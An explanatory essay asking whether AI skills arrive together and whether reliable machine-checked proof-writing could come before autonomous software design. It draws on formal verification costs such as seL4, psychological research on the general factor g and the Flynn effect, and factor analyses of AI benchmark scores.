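# Do AI capabilities arrive together, and could reliable proof-writing come before autonomous software design?

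## What does it mean to ask whether AI skills arrive together?

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. The same is true of people, and psychologists summarise the pattern with a common factor, a single variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Forecasters disagree about what this pattern implies for timing. If one factor explains most of what a model can do, abilities that seem quite different might appear within months of each other. They might also appear years apart, because one is harder or less suited to the usual training methods.

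If AI can write machine-checked proofs about software well before it can design software without supervision, engineers have some time to verify important systems before AI builds and changes software on its own. If the two skills arrive together, engineers have little or no time to do this.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do or must never do. Software verification means proving that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. People write the statements and proofs as code in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks each step. The Lean code below defines a function that reverses a list of numbers, then proves that reversing a list twice returns the original list.

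```lean
def rev : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => []
  | x :: xs => rev xs ++ [x]

theorem rev_append (xs ys : List Nat) :
    rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [rev]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, ih]

theorem rev_rev (xs : List Nat) : rev (rev xs) = xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [rev]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, rev_append, ih]
```

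The first three lines are the program. An empty list stays empty; for a longer list, the function reverses everything after the first element and then puts that element at the end. The specification is the part of the last theorem before `:= by`, which states that `rev (rev xs)` equals `xs` for every list `xs`. The rest of the theorem is a proof by induction. It proves the property for the empty list, then shows that if the property holds for some list, it also holds for that list with one more element in front. Every list can be built from the empty one in this way, so the two cases cover all lists.

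The middle theorem, `rev_append`, is there only because the proof needs it. Someone who just wanted a reversing function wouldn't have asked for it, and whoever writes the proof has to think of it. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, makes the general point in the magazine Asterisk that a proof assistant can confirm a finished proof, but you still have to find the proof. AI models are used to find proofs.

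The checker is the small trusted part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. Lean's developers call theirs the kernel, and Lean (2026) lists several independent versions by other programmers, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Kernels do have bugs, and in July 2026 one accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the failure to a missing check, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, mentions this kind of failure mainly for completeness, because verified code fails in other ways much more often.

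The problem is usually in the specification. The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the checker verifies only the proof. In the list example, a function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies `rev_rev`, because doing nothing twice returns the original list. To rule it out, somebody has to notice the gap and add a requirement, such as that the first element of the result be the last element of the input. Computer Things describes a "provably correct" function named `inc` that subtracts one from its argument, which its specification was too weak to rule out.

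Larger programs have the same problem. The main theorem about lean-zip, a file-compression program in Lean, is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Taken alone, that theorem would also hold for a program that didn't make files any smaller. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026, in which an AI agent ran the program over 105 million times on malformed inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 essay, distinguishes the gap between the specification and the implementation, which a proof closes, from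 the gap between the specification and the world, which a proof leaves open.

According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a person still has to read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but not the proof itself. That amounts to one line for a list function and much more for an operating system.

### What verification has cost

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed to be the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and took about 20 person-years.

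| Part of the work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | about 4 person-months |
| Design and code of the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | about 9 person-years |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that verifying the seL4 kernel took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. He points out that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proof would, so verification has remained a specialist pursuit. The seL4 team expected the proof for a second kernel to take less work, about 6 person-years.

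Most of the effort went into the equivalents of `rev_append`. The team first proved that a detailed working model of the kernel does only what the abstract specification permits, and then that the C code does only what the model permits. The first step took 8 person-years, and 80% of that went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. AI could take over this labour, and much less would remain, since the proof specific to seL4 took roughly thirty times as long as the abstract specification.

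That ratio makes the idea look slightly better than it is. The abstract specification was about 4,900 lines long, which is a lot for a person to understand and approve. The first proof step also led to about 300 changes in it, and about half of the changes made in that step related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. Someone who approves a specification and then gives it to an AI model should expect to have to review it again after it changes.

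Klein and colleagues assumed in their proof that the compiler and the hardware were correct. The proof also did not cover 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Re-verifying the code after adding one feature took about a person-year, even though the feature touched less than 5% of the code. But the second proof step found 144 defects in the C code, after testing and everyday use had found 16.

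### Two skills and two dates

Proof-writing assistance is AI that produces a checked proof once a person has approved the specification. Autonomous software design is AI that decides what to build, chooses the structure, and builds and maintains the result without a person directing it. The lead time runs from when AI can reliably write proofs to when it can reliably design software without supervision. It could be zero, or negative if design comes first.

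The word "reliably" is meaningless without a success rate, a task size and an amount of human help. Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, specifies most of these for mathematics in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He describes a system that takes a problem and, with no further human help, returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years.

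seL4 can serve as a yardstick for both software skills. For proof-writing, the test might be to hand over a kernel of that size with an approved specification and get back an accepted proof nine times in ten, with nobody helping on the proof. For design, it might be to hand over a general need, say a secure base for small devices, and nine times in ten get a sound kernel that the AI keeps in working order for years. Each skill arrives on the date when some AI system first passes its test. The numbers are a matter of choice. With a pass mark of five in ten, or programs of 500 lines, both dates move earlier, and there is no reason why they should move by the same amount.

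Matching the tasks by human working time does not remove the choice. The seL4 proof took people five times as long as the kernel. If difficulty for AI tracked human hours, AI would be able to design the kernel before it could prove the kernel correct, so proof-writing's lead time would be negative. A positive lead time requires proofs to be easier for AI than their length in human hours suggests.

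Reliable proof-writing may come before autonomous software design because failed proofs can be caught automatically. As Kleppmann notes, a model that writes nonsense in a proof assistant does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model can try again. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at some proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the checker identifies the valid proof. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that lacks the one idea it needs will probably lack it next time too, so the gain is smaller. Software design has no comparable checker. A person has to find out which of ten designs is good, perhaps after months of use, and is then supervising the model again. A success rate per attempt that is good enough for proofs would therefore be far too low for unsupervised design. This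 difference alone could put proof-writing first, even in a model equally good at both.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that skills develop at different speeds and proof-writing gets ahead. Writing after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Hilton thought it plausible that for several years around 2030 AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most office jobs. His main reason was that a computer can easily mark mathematical work, which helps in training. Tasks with slow or fuzzy feedback might lag by two to five years or more. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* contains a similar bet that very superhuman proof-writing will exist before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

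Hilton's case is easier to make when he compares mathematics with office work in general than with software. He judged that AI had improved at coding about as fast as at mathematics, or perhaps a little slower, and he expected software tasks that are easy to check to stay close to mathematics while vaguer ones fell behind. His argument therefore implies that proof-writing will come before autonomous software design only to the extent that design belongs with the vaguer tasks. That is probably true of deciding what to build, but not of much of the building.

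The rival hypothesis is that whatever makes a model good at proofs also makes it good at related skills. Several people who replied to Hilton leaned this way. One guessed that the Olympiad results had little to do with formal proof and came from models getting better at checking ordinary written arguments. If that ability drives progress in mathematics, it could drive progress in software engineering too. Hilton agreed about the Olympiad but still expected formal proof to matter more as the problems got harder. Another reply appealed to the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a proof is a program and the statement it proves is that program's type. A superhuman mathematician would then be, almost by definition, a superhuman programmer. This is a fair argument about writing a program to fit a given specification, but it doesn't cover choosing the specification, which is a large part of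 autonomous design. One of the people who pressed Hilton on transfer between skills still agreed that a gap of several years was plausible.

A lead time could also be of little use. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, accepted that AI would help with proving but saw much less evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification. He expected major help there only from superintelligence, if at all, by which time he thought it would be too late. He was thinking of physical systems such as machines that synthesise DNA, whose specifications require a model of biology. The objection is weaker for a kernel or a compression program, because people have already written specifications for such software.

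In January 2025, a post called *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* forecast that models able to write near-superhuman proofs in Lean would come out within months. The post was about theoretical alignment, the mathematical study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It predicted a window in which researchers could put questions to something like a brilliant mathematician on demand while AI was still comparatively poor at planning over long stretches, and in which posing questions would be the scarce skill. It gave the field two to three months to prepare, and advised researchers to write formal definitions of everything they cared about and to draw up lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each.

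One reader agreed with the direction but disputed the urgency, because the period could easily last several years. This reader saw little evidence that OpenAI's o1 and o3, the leading reasoning models of the time, had improved much outside mathematics and coding. The two estimates partly concerned different quantities. The post's two to three months were the time left before the window opened, while the reader's several years were the length of the window, which is the lead time. A forecast can be badly wrong about one and right about the other. The reader's exception for coding also matters more for software than it did for alignment theory, because any window between proofs and software design would have to appear in coding.

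Somebody then asked what the bank of questions looked like. The author answered that it did not exist yet, because there was no language for asking the questions. After a few weeks of learning Lean, the author had found that nobody had formalised most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria and computational complexity. The author started a project to define them, but it soon became too large for one undergraduate, and the winter break was over.

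## What do correlated test scores in people show?

Psychologists developed the idea of a common factor by studying people, beginning with schoolchildren. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared preparatory-school boys' exam results in four subjects with their musical ability and the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. Every pair of measures correlated positively. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores fit a rising straight line exactly, and 0 means that a straight line is no help in predicting one from the other.

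| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for the pattern in which all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. Spearman's sample was tiny (the figures for pitch come from the 22 boys who took music lessons), but later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and with many kinds of test.

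Spearman also noticed a pattern in the table. Classics correlates more strongly than English with each of the other four measures, and the ratio is similar each time, at 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music. A single shared cause would produce roughly this pattern. If each score depends partly on one common factor and partly on something specific to that test, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with the factor. The ratio between classics and English should therefore be the same whichever third test you compare them with. Spearman named the factor "General Intelligence", and psychologists now call it g. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that it accounted for 99% of the variation in classics, 74% in mathematics and 49% in music.

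He was less definite about what the factor was. He attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and the words in brackets are compatible with most of the theories that later competed with his. He also found that very similar subjects share something beyond the common factor. What two Latin exercises had in common correlated at 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common, whereas the figure for less similar activities had been about 1.

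The American psychologist John Carroll represented this extra overlap in a hierarchy of abilities he published in 1993, after surveying decades of factor studies. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The current version has about 16 broad abilities, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Mathematical knowledge falls under one of them, and technical expertise such as programming falls under another.

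### How much one factor accounts for

Researchers usually measure the strength of a common factor by the share of variance that the first principal component captures. They first rescale each test to have a variance of 1, so k tests have a total variance of k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from person to person, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1.

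If every pair of tests correlates at the same positive value r, no test deserves more weight than another, and each gets a weight of 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing by the total gives the share:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Twelve tests that all correlate at 0.45 give (1 + 11 × 0.45)/12, or 50%. Four tests with exactly the same correlations give 59%.

| Number of tests | Share if r = 0 | Share if r = 0.45 |
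|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 59% |
| 12 | 8% | 50% |
| 50 | 2% | 46% |

Short sets of tests therefore exaggerate the factor. Even with four completely unrelated tests, it explains a quarter of the variance, because it is the weighted sum of scores that explains the most, and any one test already explains a quarter. As more tests are added, the share falls towards the average correlation, r, so r is a better number to compare across studies.

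Ilić and Gignac give an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between people's test scores, with a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the first component's share at 40 to 60%. Spearman's six measures had an average correlation of 0.61, which means the first component accounts for about 68% of their variance.

Real correlations are never all equal, and when they differ, the formula gives a minimum for the share. In one of Krakauer's calculations for AI models, four tests have an average correlation of 0.43, and the share is 64%, compared with 57% from the formula. The 64% is above the usual human range of 40 to 60%, although the average correlation is slightly lower than the usual human one.

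A person's abilities can also be quite uneven when the share is 50%. In the twelve-test example, each test correlates with the first component at about 0.7. If scores follow the usual bell curve, people who are one standard deviation above average on the component are ahead of about 84% of the population on it, but about one in six of them will still score below average on any particular test.

### Several causes, one pattern

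As a statistic, g is well established, but psychologists still disagree about whether it corresponds to a single thing in the mind or brain. Spearman later proposed a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested processing speed, working memory or brain size. One argument for a real underlying ability is that g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, according to Krakauer. This is good evidence that g doesn't depend much on the choice of tests, but it isn't evidence that g has only one cause.

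Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary and critic of Spearman, showed how the correlations could arise without any general ability. He proposed that the mind contains many small, unrelated processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 1,000 processes and each test score is the sum of a random 500, any two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses. Their scores will then correlate at about 0.5, even though no process takes part in every test.

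Some evidence fits the theory poorly. Critics pointed out that a few very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although a narrow test should sample few processes. Repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards, although the two tasks look nearly identical. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability and leaves the rest intact, which is hard to explain if every ability is spread over hundreds of shared parts.

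Process overlap theory, proposed by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway in 2016, is a more structured version of sampling. In this theory, tests draw on general processes, mainly those that control attention, and on processes specific to one kind of content (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain how this produces Carroll's hierarchy. All tests correlate because they share the pool of general processes, and tests with similar content cluster because they also share specific processes. On this view, an IQ score is an index of several abilities rather than a reflection of one underlying ability (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). A stock market index similarly summarises share prices without causing them. Kovacs and Conway ran simulations with no single general ability and still got data that fit a model with a general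 factor at the top.

The remaining explanation is mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where biologists use it for species that share a habitat. The level xᵢ of each ability changes over time according to

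dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets how quickly the ability grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts it. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is the level the ability would reach on its own plus what the other abilities add.

The main simulation had 1,000 imaginary people with 16 abilities each. The limits Kᵢ were independent of one another, so somebody with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another. Every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05. Solving the equations for this case gives

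xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Every final score contains the same sum, so the scores correlate at about 0.51 even though the limits are uncorrelated. The help also raises the average ability from 3 to 12. When van der Maas and colleagues removed the help and made the limits themselves correlate at 0.5, as a single underlying cause would, the scores again correlated at about 0.5. A one-factor model fitted both sets of data. In this simple case, mutualism and the single cause are statistically equivalent, so no amount of test data from one point in time could distinguish them. When abilities helped each other more within four groups than between them, the mutualism model also produced group factors under a general one, much as in Carroll's hierarchy.

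If g is a single cause, two people with the same g score have the same amount of that cause. In the mutualism model, one of them might have reached that score through a very high limit for memory and the other through a very high limit for language, with the benefits spreading to all their other abilities.

The three explanations also differ on what would happen if one thing improved. Raising a single common cause would raise every ability that depends on it. Under a sampling theory, only the tests that use the improved process would benefit. Under mutualism, the improvement would spread gradually, mostly to the abilities with the strongest links. To find out which is right, researchers have to intervene or follow the same people over time. Biologists have not found a generally accepted single cause, which counts somewhat against the common-cause explanation, though a failed search is weak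 evidence about something as complicated as the brain.

### Differences between people and growth within a person

All of the correlations above compare people with other people, so they provide very little evidence about the order in which any one person acquires skills. Spearman's school could have taught Latin from age seven and French only from eleven. At thirteen, the boys who were good at Latin might still have been the ones who were good at French, with a correlation of 0.83 despite the four-year gap.

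Correlations also leave out the average score on each test, because they are calculated from how far each person is from that average. If every boy in the school gains 20 marks in French and none in mathematics, the correlation between the two subjects stays the same.

A correlation across people can even be the reverse of the one within a person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but almost anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more mistakes. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that a factor that accounts for differences between people need not describe how any of those people work or change. In 2004, Peter Molenaar set out two conditions for applying findings about differences between people to changes within a person. Everyone has to follow the same process, and its statistical properties,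 such as the average and the spread, have to stay constant over time. A child who is learning fails the second condition, since learning changes the average.

In the mutualism model, the correlations between adult abilities do not depend on how fast each ability grows, because the growth rates aᵢ do not appear in the equation for the final levels. One ability could grow at a tenth of the speed of another, and so arrive much later, without changing the adult correlations. In a variant by the psychologist Paul van Geert, one ability does not begin to grow until another has reached a certain level, so the two are closely connected but one always comes first.

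The timing of different abilities can still be linked. In the mutualism model, an ability grows faster when the ones that help it are already strong, so a delay in one ability slows the growth of those it helps. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the abilities help each other. Correlations between adults' test scores are a poor guide to that strength, because a single common cause can produce the same correlations even if no ability helps another.

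Psychologists have mostly studied these questions separately. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) trace this to a division Lee Cronbach described in 1957 between research on the mechanisms all minds share and research on how people differ. Almost everything known about g comes from the research on differences between people.

### The Flynn effect

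Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about one standard deviation (15 IQ points) per generation for much of the twentieth century. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, shows that correlated skills don't have to improve at the same rate. Scores on the subtests of an IQ test correlate strongly in any one year, yet their averages rose by very different amounts.

In his 2007 book *What Is Intelligence?*, Flynn compared American children who took versions of the Wechsler test between the late 1940s and 2002. The gains below are on a scale where one standard deviation is 15 points.

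| Subtest | What the child does | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | says what two things have in common | 24 points |
| Block Design | copies patterns with coloured blocks | 16 points |
| Comprehension | explains everyday rules and situations | 11 points |
| Vocabulary | defines words | 4 points |
| Arithmetic | solves sums in words | 2 points |
| Information | answers questions of general knowledge | 2 points |

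A rise in g alone can't account for this. If only g had risen, each subtest would have risen in proportion to its correlation with g, so Similarities would have to correlate with g 12 times as strongly as Information does. Since no correlation can exceed 1, Information could correlate with g at no more than about 0.08. Under a one-factor model, its correlation with Similarities could then be no higher than 0.08. The two subtests actually correlate at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, so most of the gain on Similarities must have come from something that raised Information scores much less.

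Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues tested the idea more generally in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), allowing for broad abilities as well as g. A test is measurement invariant between generations if people with the same underlying abilities can expect the same score on each subtest, regardless of generation. If that holds, any rise in average scores reflects a rise in the abilities the test is supposed to measure.

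Wicherts and colleagues examined five data sets, including Dutch adults tested in 1967 and 1999 and Dutch children tested in 1982 and 1993. Invariance failed because, on some subtests but not others, the later generation scored higher than its underlying abilities would predict, by about the same amount at every level of ability. Some of the rise was therefore particular to individual subtests. Greater familiarity with a type of question could cause this, as could teaching that happens to practise it. Changes in the underlying abilities could not explain all of the gains, but the study did not show that those abilities had stayed the same.

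More recent changes don't all go in the same direction. When 98 sixteen-year-olds took both the latest Wechsler test for adults and the children's version from about ten years earlier, the results implied a gain of 3.0 points in fluid reasoning and a loss of 1.8 in working memory. The sample is small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a split like this is hard to explain if changes in a single ability drive changes in all the others.

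The Flynn effect is compatible with g being a real cause, because g may explain why some children in a given year do better than others, while something else explains why the average child of 2002 did better than the average child of 1947. Similarly, genes account for most of the differences in height among well-fed people, but better food accounts for much of the increase in average height over the past two centuries. The Flynn effect is much harder to reconcile with the idea that g fixes how fast each skill improves.

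The comparison is also between generations, so it doesn't show how any individual child's scores changed. That may not matter much for the question of timing, since successive AI models are also more like generations than like one growing child.

Flynn argued that the gains were uneven because schools and jobs had come to reward sorting things into abstract categories, which the Similarities subtest measures, but had put much less new emphasis on general knowledge or mental arithmetic. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that their model could account for this if it included links between particular abilities and the environment. A change in what people practise would then raise some abilities directly, and the rest only through any benefit they get from those improvements.

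## How strongly do AI benchmark scores correlate?

AI models' scores also form a positive manifold, usually a stronger one than human scores do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. In most large collections of benchmark scores, two tests correlate at 0.7 to 0.8 across models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 across people. Estimates of how much variance the common factor explains vary far more, from 25% to 90%. Much of that spread seems to come from which models and tests researchers chose and how they handled missing scores.

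### Early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and included several sizes of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers concluded that three factors explained the scores best. Comprehension of text accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next word) for 31%, and reasoning for 17%.

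Much of this apparent evidence against a single strong factor comes from the method. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, choosing them so that each task depends mainly on one, and this divides any general factor among the three. Any 27 tests with an average correlation of 0.56 must have a first principal component that explains at least 58% of the variance. The comprehension and reasoning factors also correlated with each other at 0.51.

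Language modelling was less closely related to the other two factors. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with next-word prediction (−0.50). With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly, but a second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same groups.

The number of factors is partly the researcher's choice. *IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. One criterion for choosing the number was that the factors together explain 85% of the variance, which a single factor rarely does.

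Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near copies of one another, so they removed those with almost identical scores or names, which left 591. Looser rules, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Their average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The first principal component would have accounted for at least 75%, because it includes some of the variation specific to each test, which factor analysis excludes.

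Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. Gignac had earlier defined artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks, but a model may do well on a test because it has trained on similar material. If the scores mostly reflect achievement, they are a weaker guide to skills that developers have not yet trained models for.

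In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used the correlations to predict how models would do on other tasks. Kearns (2026) describes their method in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few principal components, then substituted those components for model size in the equations researchers use to predict performance. Kearns predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately with a method that also allowed for measurement error, so principal components are a useful summary of benchmark scores but not the best one.

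Zhu (2026) tried something similar on recent models in *One Capability or Many*, using four tests that imitate paid professional work or require many steps of tool use. Zhu hid one of these tests at a time and predicted its scores from 11 others. A plain average of those 11 scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The 11 always included the other three work-like tests, so the prediction was easier than it would have been from academic tests alone.

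### Recent measurements

Two of the recent studies used data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests on most leading models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 tests. Every test had a correlation above 0.76 with that factor. Zhu used the 96 model configurations (models at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 tests in the study. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance, and the average rank correlation between tests was 0.79. A rank correlation compares how two tests order the models and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

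Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch AI's notes on method have these two figures reversed, but that is probably a mistake, because its summary describes correlations as nearly as high across categories as within them. The notes also give the number of tests as 15, while the summary gives 17.

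Some of Epoch AI's correlations use only five models that were scored on both benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Individual correlations therefore mean little, though the median across a hundred or so pairs of benchmarks is more stable.

The lowest figures come from tests of agents. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that turns the model's text into actions such as running a command or clicking a button. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) combined results from 30 agent benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, office work, use of graphical interfaces, and function calling, which means choosing and running the right software tool. Across 55 models, the first component of the five group scores explained 54.8% of the variance,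 and reaching 80% took three components. With individual benchmarks instead of groups, the first component explained only 25.0% to 33.5%.

All of these studies inferred their factors from the scores. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers instead specify several possible structures beforehand and compare how well each one fits. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures, using answers from more than 4,000 openly available models to the questions in six tests. They preferred a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and on a factor specific to the test the question comes from.

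The bifactor model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than a single general factor did on held-out data, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with six unrelated factors, one per test, also scored 0.95 but fitted the correlations between questions worst. Even the preferred factor model understated how closely questions in different tests were related. Some of the more flexible factor models still fitted well after Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the tests, so a test's name doesn't fully indicate what its questions have in common.

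The test-specific factors can move in opposite directions. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test and worse on the factor for MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. The general factor is also a poor guide to which models are the very best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, about 90% of those in the top tenth of the public leaderboard stayed in the top tenth, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

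| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | exploratory factor analysis | average correlation 0.56; three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | average correlation 0.73; general factor 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | exploratory factor analysis | eight factors |
| Epoch AI | at least 5 per pair of tests | 15 or 17 | rank correlations | median 0.73 |
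| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | exploratory factor analysis | one factor, 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | principal components | average rank correlation 0.79; first component 79% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, by group | 55 | 5 groups of agent tests | principal components | first component 54.8% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, by benchmark | 162 to 169 | 9 to 28 agent tests | principal components of ranks | first component 25.0% to 33.5% |
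| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | confirmatory factor analysis | a general factor plus one for each test |

### Why the results differ

Benchmarks correlate more strongly when the models tested span a wider range of ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability with a variance of 3 and a test-specific factor with a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If we keep only models of similar ability, without changing the models or the tests, the standard deviation of general ability might halve, which would cut its variance to 0.75. The correlation would then drop to 0.75/(0.75 + 1), or 0.43, and with 12 tests the first component's share of the variance would drop from 77% to 48%.

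Real collections differ in range by at least this much. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in a similar order, while another covers only models released since December 2024. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the first factor's share of the tests' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate this change precisely, and the 95% interval ran from a drop of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

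The range of models also makes comparisons with people misleading. A sample that includes both GPT-2 and a 2025 model is a bit like a sample of toddlers and adults, in which all mental tests would correlate strongly. A share of 75% for AI and 45% for people therefore doesn't show that AI abilities are more unified than human ones.

Missing scores can have the opposite effect. Krsteski and colleagues filled each gap with the average for that benchmark or group, which assumes that a model is average at anything it wasn't tested on. If a fraction m of the scores is missing at random, this multiplies every correlation by 1 − m. For example, nine tests that correlate at 0.73 have a first component that explains 76% of the variance. If three quarters of the scores were missing and filled in this way, it would explain only 27%, which is within the range they found for individual benchmarks. Their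 largest table had 169 models, and a benchmark needed results from only five of them to be included. Missing scores could therefore explain much of the difference between *Messier* and the other studies.

Zhu dropped every configuration with a missing score instead of filling in the missing scores, which reduced the sample from 421 to 96. Those 96 are mostly models that somebody thought were worth testing on every benchmark, so the result may not hold for the rest.

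As with people, using only a few tests exaggerates the factor. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in five tests of 19 models. The first component must explain at least 20% of the variance across the five groups in *Messier*, but only about 4% across 28 separate benchmarks. Averaging within groups also cancels some of the noise in individual benchmarks, so the two *Messier* results are more compatible than they look.

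Similar tests correlate more, but it can be hard to tell which tests are similar. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks meant to measure understanding of the physical world. Their first component had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the first component of a set of general benchmarks, although general capability explained only about half of the agreement between individual pairs. A factor common to the usual tests doesn't necessarily extend to every new one. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles, the scores correlated at just 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

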